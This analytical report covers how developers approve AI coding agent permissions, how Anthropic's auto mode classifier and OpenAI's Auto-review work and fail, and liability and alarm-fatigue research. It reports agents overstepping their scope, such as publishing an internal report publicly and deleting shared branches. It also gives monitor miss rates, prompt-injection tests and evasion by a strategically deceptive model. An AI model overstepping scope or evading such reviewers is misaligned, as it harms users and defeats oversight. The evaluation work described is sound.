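Two surveys from autumn 2026 suggest that careless approval is common among working developers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

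They also said they were selective. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never let an agent run commands with full administrator rights. Clinicians and nurses sort their alerts in a similar way. If developers sort requests as well as they believe, they should do better with dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, but a survey cannot measure how well they sort them.

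Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who knew of none (70% compared with 43%). Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

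Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Having something concrete to check may help, or careful people may be more likely both to inspect the comparison and to scrutinize these actions.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm at the level of deleting rows from a live database, caused by actions the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

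These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involve a serious incident, and the systems flag all 10. If the flagged sessions total 159 in manual mode and 417 in auto mode, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic does not give the number of flagged sessions or their share of all sessions.

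Users also chose their own mode, and some keep manual review for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions because the work in them is riskier.

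A third difficulty is that a person did not necessarily see every action in a manual session. Many users rely on broad allow-rules, so some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt. In that case, part of the 6.3% would reflect the effect of switching prompts off. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

### How the classifier works

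Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, because the programmer can inspect and undo the edits later. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain instructions planted to hijack the agent (prompt injection). A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

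By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data externally, deleting cloud storage in bulk, releasing software to live systems and destroying files that existed before the session. In one case inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. In another, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. The engineering post lists this as an action auto mode should block, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

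When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish its changes. Such a limit can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold.

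### The classifier's errors

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err on the side of flagging actions, gives a yes or no answer. If it flags one, the model evaluates it again, this time reasoning before deciding. The engineering post gives error rates for each stage.

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated) |
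|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reducing false alarms usually increases misses. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also makes the classifier miss two to three times as many dangerous actions.

The 17% matters most because it concerns actions the agent really attempted, but it represents only about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

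In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

The false-alarm rate also helps in judging a claim from Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic and its customer present this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. But if it wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, a session of 26 safe actions has a 10% chance of at least one block:

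$$1 - 0.996^{26} \approx 0.10$$

The Gusto figure is therefore about what one would see if the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, which runs without the classifier, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

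### OpenAI's automated reviewer

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can edit chosen files and run local commands but cannot use the network. It requests approval when it needs to act outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent reviews these requests instead of the user. OpenAI describes this in its documentation as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions.

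Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and asked the user after the other 3, so a person would have faced 3 requests instead of 720. Those 3 would have been much more likely to deserve attention. People might read them more carefully as a result, but these figures cannot show whether they would.

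Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of agents overstepping. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead it. They add that it would not protect against a model strategically hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### When the user has not stated the limits

Independent researchers got far worse results when they tested these reviewers on vaguer requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 routine maintenance tasks, with some limits deliberately left unstated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The user meant only their own files but did not say so. The agent proposed deleting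 a colleague's files, and the automated reviewer approved.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 54% (13 of 24) | 93% (78 of 84) | 80% (28 of 35) |
| Permitted actions blocked | 37% (19 of 52) | 10% (12 of 116) | 31% (15 of 49) |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

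With the original requests, chance could explain any difference between how often the reviewers blocked forbidden actions and how often they blocked permitted ones. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the reviewers did not have the rule forbidding the action, because it appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Once Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers approved forbidden actions and blocked permitted ones much less often. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

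The samples are small, and the reviewers were inconsistent. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. Switching to a stronger model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code appeared to improve only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the software treats as a block.

This result limits what one can conclude from the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. A reviewer could tell that the command in that experiment was dangerous without knowing anything about the project. Deleting old files, however, is dangerous only if they belong to someone else, and the programmer may be the only one who knows whose they are. Programmers can therefore catch mistakes that an automated reviewer cannot, but only if they read the prompts before approving them.

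### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, 2026 as an optional preview for teams, and opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the next week. By November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted sessions still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

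The company has a commercial interest in the change as well as a safety argument for it. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This makes the product more useful and probably increases its use.

The new default is very likely safer for users who clicked through every prompt, but it may not be for those who read them, who now have to switch back to manual mode to keep the old protection. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode. Car owners mostly leave safety features on their factory settings, and if programmers are similar, many careful reviewers will stop reviewing without really deciding to. Anthropic still recommends that users check the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

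Users who start their sessions in bypass mode have the most to gain, because any competent reviewer is better than none. This argument doesn't depend on the experiment with testers. But the new default reaches these users least, because Claude Code keeps a different starting mode if they have already chosen one in their settings, though it may ask once whether they want to change. Before the new default, 25% of sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic could repeat that count to show how many users agreed to change.

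## Legal liability when a safeguard was off, overridden or ignored

When someone disables or dismisses a safeguard and a person is hurt, a court may have to decide who pays. The decision also affects people outside the case, because companies design products and professionals do their jobs partly to avoid being sued. Courts have decided few such cases, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with mock jurors and from lawyers' arguments.

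People and companies are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and someone is hurt as a result. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, often even if the manufacturer was careful. A product can be defective because of its design or because of inadequate warnings. If several parties contributed to the harm, many courts divide the fault between them by percentage. A user who overrides a warning may therefore be negligent, and the manufacturer may also be liable if its design made the override likely.

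### Why vendors prefer too many warnings

Vendors of prescribing software face more legal risk from leaving an alert out than from adding a useless one. A patient harmed by a drug combination can sue over the missing alert. Useless alerts waste a few seconds at a time for thousands of doctors, none of whom has much of a legal claim. If the clutter makes a doctor miss an important alert, the log will record that the software displayed it and the doctor dismissed it.

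In a 2011 paper in *Health Affairs*, the doctor Aaron Kesselheim and several colleagues found that vendors sharply limit hospitals' ability to change alerts, because the vendors fear liability if a hospital removes one that could have prevented an injury. According to a *Q&A* in HealthExec, Kesselheim complained that most systems do not separate urgent warnings from trivial ones.

Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that the legal danger was smaller than vendors feared, and that vendors, hospitals and doctors could use fewer, better-targeted warnings without a high risk of litigation. To reduce the risk further, they recommended stronger government regulation of the software and international guidelines that highlight the most important warnings. A vendor that followed such a guideline could tell a court that experts had agreed on which warnings to leave out.

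This is legal analysis, not a court ruling, and fear of lawsuits may only partly explain the excess of alerts. Adding a pair of drugs to a database is easy, but deciding which pairs to drop takes expert time. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, observed that the software market had not solved the problem. A shared guideline would help with both the legal risk and the work, but the databases still disagree about how severe many interactions are.

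### The override log as evidence

Prescribing software typically records who overrode an alert, when, and often why. Ridgely and Greenberg note that electronic systems generally capture this information better than paper records did. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient on warfarin, dismisses the alert about bleeding and selects "will monitor" from the menu. If nobody orders a blood test and the patient bleeds, the log is evidence that the doctor knew the risk and chose a precaution but did not take it. Without the alert, the patient's lawyer would need other evidence that the doctor knew or should have known of the risk.

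*Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (Greenberg and Ridgely, 2011) warned that too many alerts may increase doctors' legal risk. Doctors override most drug interaction alerts, so a lawyer investigating an injury will often find a dismissed warning in the record, even if dismissing it was reasonable at the time.

The same records could help the doctor. If a hospital can show that a particular alert is right only one time in 50, dismissing it looks much more reasonable. For this reason, legal scholars have suggested using data on alerts' accuracy as evidence in malpractice cases.

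But fear of lawsuits could discourage hospitals from collecting those data. A hospital that logs hidden alerts to check its filter also creates a list of warnings it had but did not show. US law keeps some safety reviews confidential, but a cautious legal department might still prefer not to keep such a list.

### Mock jurors and AI advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how the public judges doctors who follow or reject AI advice. They gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor's decision led to harm in every scenario, and participants assessed the doctor's liability.

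When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect doctors in the same way. One explanation is that people give doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI, so a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice gets only the first kind of credit.

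Stremitzer said in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that the results contradict a common opinion that the liability system might undermine the use of AI tools. He still advised doctors not to follow an AI they strongly believe is wrong, because rejecting its advice could prevent harm.

A second experiment is closer to the case of an ignored warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 participants considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain in one case and lung cancer in the other. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi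 and Shroff, 2025) also summarises the results.

| Share of participants who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist fared worse when an AI had found the problem than when there was no AI, by 16.6 percentage points in one case and 13.5 in the other. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist gave little protection.

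Participants judged a single scan on which the AI was right. A working radiologist sees many flags, and when a disease is rare, most of them may be false. If radiologists fear being sued over a flag they wrongly dismiss, they may follow nearly every flag, and healthy patients would then have unnecessary scans and treatment. The experiment did not test whether radiologists behave this way.

Information about the AI's errors changed some judgements. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the brain bleed, half the participants sided with the patient. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that this fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing. If an AI that rarely misses a bleed also missed this one, the bleed was probably hard to see. The finding supports giving jurors accuracy data, though a figure that helps the defence in one case could hurt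 it in another.

A follow-up study, which Penn State announced in March 2026, tested whether reading a scan twice affected how often people blamed the radiologist. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the study's scenario, in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once, and 53% blamed one who had read it twice.

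The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the second reading seems to have counted as evidence of care. That gives hospitals a legal reason to require two readings. They should also check whether a second reading catches more bleeds, because it may protect the radiologist from liability without helping the patient.

The exact percentages may not apply in court, because real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, and many lawsuits settle before a jury hears them. But what doctors, hospitals and developers believe about liability can affect their decisions long before a trial. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, a 2021 reply to Tobia and colleagues, argues that liability is likely to influence whether doctors follow AI advice and whether hospitals adopt the tools.

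### The Uber prosecution

Prosecutors charged the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but not Uber, which had designed the operator's job. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

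These outcomes are little guide to how a court would have divided the fault. Because the operator pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's decisions to remove the second crew member and turn off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The decision not to charge Uber was also not a finding that the company had acted reasonably.

A person in the driver's seat is probably easier to prosecute than a company in such cases. Prosecutors had video of the operator looking down before the crash. To convict Uber, they would have had to connect the death to choices several engineers and managers had made months earlier.

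### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

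The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes the warnings McGee had received.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
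| The three months he owned the car | He received 23 "strikeouts", which disabled Autopilot because he was not paying attention |
| Earlier on the same drive | He received one strikeout and a total of five audible warnings |
| 66 seconds before the crash | A visual alert told him that cruise control would not brake |
| As he reached for the phone | The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but gave no warning and did not brake |
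| 1.65 seconds before the crash | Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert |

After a strikeout, McGee could get Autopilot back by pulling over, putting the car in park and then back into drive. He often did.

Tesla (2025) used this history to argue that McGee had ignored or overridden every safety feature and had caused the crash alone. The plaintiffs used it to argue that Tesla's warnings were not working and that Tesla had recorded his misuse without seriously restricting his access. A logged warning can therefore be evidence against the company that issued it as well as the person who dismissed it.

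One of the plaintiffs' experts said Tesla could have disabled automatic steering for a week after three forced shutdowns. The experts also argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that type of road. Tesla's manual said it was not intended for such roads. But the experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. The parties agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the five seconds before it happened.

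In June 2025, the court rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was indisputably the only substantial cause, because an injury can have more than one. The ruling left the question of Tesla's responsibility to a jury, which assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for the plaintiffs' losses | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million |
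| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant at the trial. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up 82% of what Tesla owes.

The amount is still in dispute. Tesla says punitive damages cannot exceed three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times all of the compensation (Michigan Public, 2025), which would leave the whole award in place.

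The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) records still listed the appeal as pending in August. The verdict is one jury's decision and does not bind other courts.

The verdict is also a better guide to claims by injured bystanders than to claims by drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. A manufacturer could therefore owe large damages or none for the same defect, depending on who was hurt.

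### Would liability make cars safer?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that the verdict will deter manufacturers from offering new safety features, because a company may prefer to add none if adding one creates a duty to add others. The brief also warns that automatic braking for objects outside the car's lane would cause more phantom braking.

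The trade-off with phantom braking is real, but only one of the plaintiffs' three proposals involved braking. The other two were to monitor drivers better and to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, which the plaintiffs noted General Motors already did with Super Cruise. A manufacturer could respond to the verdict by adding the same restriction. The brief's prediction that companies will abandon safety features is an advocate's claim and does not rest on a measured effect.

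The verdict also gives companies a reason to act when their own logs show that a user keeps ignoring warnings. But companies could respond by keeping fewer logs instead, which courts can discourage by punishing companies that withhold data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

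### What vehicle data can prove

A crash in Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026, shows why knowing whether a system was on is not enough. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026).

Preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) support part of that account. The driver had engaged the software, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed.

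McGee had also overridden his car's speed control by pressing the accelerator, but never more than 20% of the way, and Autopilot kept steering. The parties in his case still disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had disabled automatic braking. To settle such a dispute, investigators need to know which functions were active at each moment and how the driver's actions affected them.

The data from Katy do not show why the driver pressed the pedal, and the NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its findings. Prosecutors had already charged him with manslaughter, as Covering Katy reports. The victim's family sued both the driver and Tesla, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026). Tesla gave its account of the data four days after the crash, more than three weeks before the NTSB confirmed the override. When a manufacturer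 is also a defendant, investigators and plaintiffs need access to the original data so that they don't have to rely on the manufacturer's account.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

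The criminal case in Tempe fits this pattern well. The operator was convicted, while the company that gave her a monitoring job people do badly was not charged. But she was partly to blame, because her phone had distracted her from the road. Elish's idea better explains why the company was not charged than why the operator was.

Benavides fits the pattern Elish describes less well. The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but he was speeding and not looking at the road, and the jury still ordered Tesla to pay far more than its share of the compensation. Plaintiffs seeking money have good reason to sue a company that can pay, and civil courts can hold the company liable without clearing the driver. The pattern therefore seems stronger in criminal law than in civil law, although two cases are far too few to establish that.

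Participants in the mock-jury studies judged only the doctor, so the studies don't show how jurors would divide blame between the doctor and the AI's developer. A better experiment would let participants blame either or both, and vary how much control the doctor actually had.

Permission prompts could put programmers in a similar position. If an AI agent deletes a database after a programmer clicks "approve", the logged click will look like informed consent. But in Anthropic's experiment, 86% of professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command. An employer or court that treated the click as proof of unusual carelessness would be blaming the programmer for something most of those testers did.

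### The EU's new rules for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and replaces rules from 1985. No court has applied it yet. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is supplied inside a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

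An injured person still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Several changes matter when a safeguard was off or ignored:

- Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. The directive's explanatory text includes some foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lack of concentration.
- A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe in law just by adding warnings.
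- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A breach of mandatory safety rules, which may include the EU AI Act's duty to provide for human oversight, can also create that presumption.
- A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from software updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

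The rule on warnings should weaken the incentive to over-warn, because a long list of alerts will not excuse a bad design. Some incentive will remain, since a missing warning can still be a defect.

Bystanders may gain the most from the directive, because it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person when someone else also contributed to the harm. If a European court found the same defect and losses as in Benavides, Tesla could owe the full $129 million in compensation instead of a third of it, although it could then try to recover part of that from the driver. If the injured person had ignored the warning, the court could reduce or refuse compensation.

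Carmakers also have a defence when a defect results from following the law. This defence should protect them if someone is hurt after a driver uses the off switch that EU rules require for speed assistance. It would not cover an off switch for another safeguard if the law does not require that switch.

The directive will give much less protection to businesses that use AI coding agents, because only individuals can claim. The covered losses include death, injury, damage to personal property and the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, that person may have a claim against the agent's manufacturer, but a company that loses its customer database will have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law.

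## What the cases have in common and where they differ

People switch off, override or ignore safeguards as different as a vibrating car seat and a line of computer code. The table compares how often each safeguard interrupts, how often it is useful, and who gains from it. A blank cell means the figure is missing. For controllers' altitude warnings, the useful share is the percentage that were not nuisance alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put the nuisance share at 61% in US facilities that handle aircraft near airports and 91% in the centres that handle them en route.

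| Safeguard | Warnings per unit of use | Share useful | Cost of each interruption | Effort to switch off | Who benefits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | 37 per 100 miles | | Beep or vibration | Button or menu, often stays off | Driver, other road users | Driver |
| Forward collision alert | 1.1 per 100 miles | 8% to 19% | Beep or vibration | A setting, often stays off | Driver, people ahead | Driver |
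| Automatic braking | | | Sudden slowing | Two actions in Europe, back on at next start | Driver, people ahead, pedestrians | Driver, within legal limits |
| Audible speed warning | | | Beep | In the EU, back on at next start | Driver, people nearby | Driver |
| Medication alert | On 26% of orders | About 9% | One or more clicks | One click per alert | Patient | Doctor, and the hospital that picks the alerts |
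| Bedside monitor | 187 per bed per day | 1% to 13% | Often a walk to the bedside | Silencing is easy, but changing limits may need a doctor's order | Patient | Nurse, under hospital policy |
| Controllers' altitude warning | 18 a day at Guam | At most 9% to 39% | A look at the radar, perhaps a call | A software change | Crew and passengers | Aviation regulator |
| Permission prompt | 72 per 1,000 agent actions | | The agent waits | One click or one broad rule | User, employer, people whose data is at risk | User, within the employer's limits |

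"Useful" means something different in each row, so only large differences between rows matter. In every row with a figure, most of the warnings are not useful. That includes forward collision alerts, which most drivers keep on, so a low share of useful warnings can't be the whole reason people reject a safeguard.

### How often the warning interrupts

Cars offer the best comparison because the same driver gets two kinds of warning in the same vehicle. In the General Motors field test, lane alerts came about 34 times as often as imminent-collision alerts, and Equinox drivers had lane warning off for about four times as much of their driving as collision warning. Automotive Fleet's *Many Drivers Turn Off Lane Departure Warning* (2016) reports that IIHS found an even sharper split among Honda owners. Of 184 cars at two Virginia dealerships, two-thirds had lane warning off, but only one had forward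 collision warning off. These owners evidently didn't object to warnings in general.

Exposure also seems to matter within the lane system. Flannagan and colleagues found that Equinox drivers who spent more time over the right-hand line tended to have lane warning off more. Drivers whose monthly mileage was one standard deviation above average had over 40% greater odds of having it off.

Something similar may be happening with permission prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code users with their own allow-rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. New users or changes in the product could account for some of that growth, but it resembles the slow rise in Equinox owners who stopped using lane warning.

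### Laboratory tests of the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore or delay responding to real warnings after false ones. Breznitz, the psychologist who wrote *Cry Wolf* (1984), studied it by threatening people with an electric shock. In one experiment, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. People who decide that early have little evidence about the present threat, so they probably rely heavily on their past experience of warnings. But fear of a shock is a poor model for how people respond to a lane alert, because lane alerts cause little fear.

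It is easier to measure how much people discount unreliable alarms. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports experiments in which about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all or nearly none.

Matching is a bad strategy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are real and a person responds to a random 25%, they miss three-quarters of the real ones and make the right choice only 62.5% of the time ($0.25^2 + 0.75^2$), compared with 75% for someone who ignores every alarm. On the children's ward in Philadelphia, where 1% of alarms needed action, nurses who matched at random would miss 99 of every 100 real alarms. Nurses clearly do better, so they must be using other information.

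Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments to test the value of giving people information to check alarms against. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, most participants left many of them unanswered. This effect was much smaller when participants could check whether an alarm was right, regardless of how much effort the check took. The workload from other tasks did affect the result.

**False alarms compared with misses.** Dixon and colleagues had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while also watching a hard-to-read gauge and reporting when it left its safe range. The gauge failed in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no help, and the others had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure.

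| Aid | Alerts that were right | Silences that were right | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.88 seconds |

Both flawed aids were right in 60% of trials, but the one prone to false alarms hurt performance far more. Students who used it took more than twice as long to report failures as students with no aid, and they detected them less accurately. They still agreed with 93% of its correct alerts, so they were still heeding them. Dixon and colleagues think they were double-checking the gauge each time.

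The aid prone to false alarms also gave alerts nine times as often as the one prone to misses, so the experiment can't separate the harm of false alarms from the harm of frequent interruptions. There were only eight students in each group (one of whom the researchers later excluded), and half the trials contained a failure, far more than is normal in a car or a cockpit. However, an earlier drone simulation supports the double-checking account. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

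In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed drivers short dashcam clips and played beeps to warn of hazards. In the first experiment, the beeps missed 20% of hazards but never gave a false alarm, and drivers found hazards faster when the beeps sounded. In the second, 48 drivers heard 100 beeps each, of which 20 were false alarms for one group and 50 for the other. The beeps did not help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately.

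The second experiment also differed in that only half the clips contained hazards, and drivers found most of them without help, which left little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe suggest why some simulator studies had found drivers more tolerant. Those studies gave each driver eight false alarms or fewer, and people may stop using a warning after a certain number of false alarms, whatever the rate. At the General Motors rates, a driver would get 20 lane alerts in about 53 miles and 20 imminent-collision alerts in about 1,800 miles. Nobody has tested whether such a limit exists on the road, where drivers have weeks to forget earlier false alarms.

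### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) is the best field test of the cry-wolf effect, and it did not find one. The study examined radar records surrounding 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they missed real ones or responded more slowly. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five facilities and also found no link between the false-alert rate and aircraft actually getting too close.

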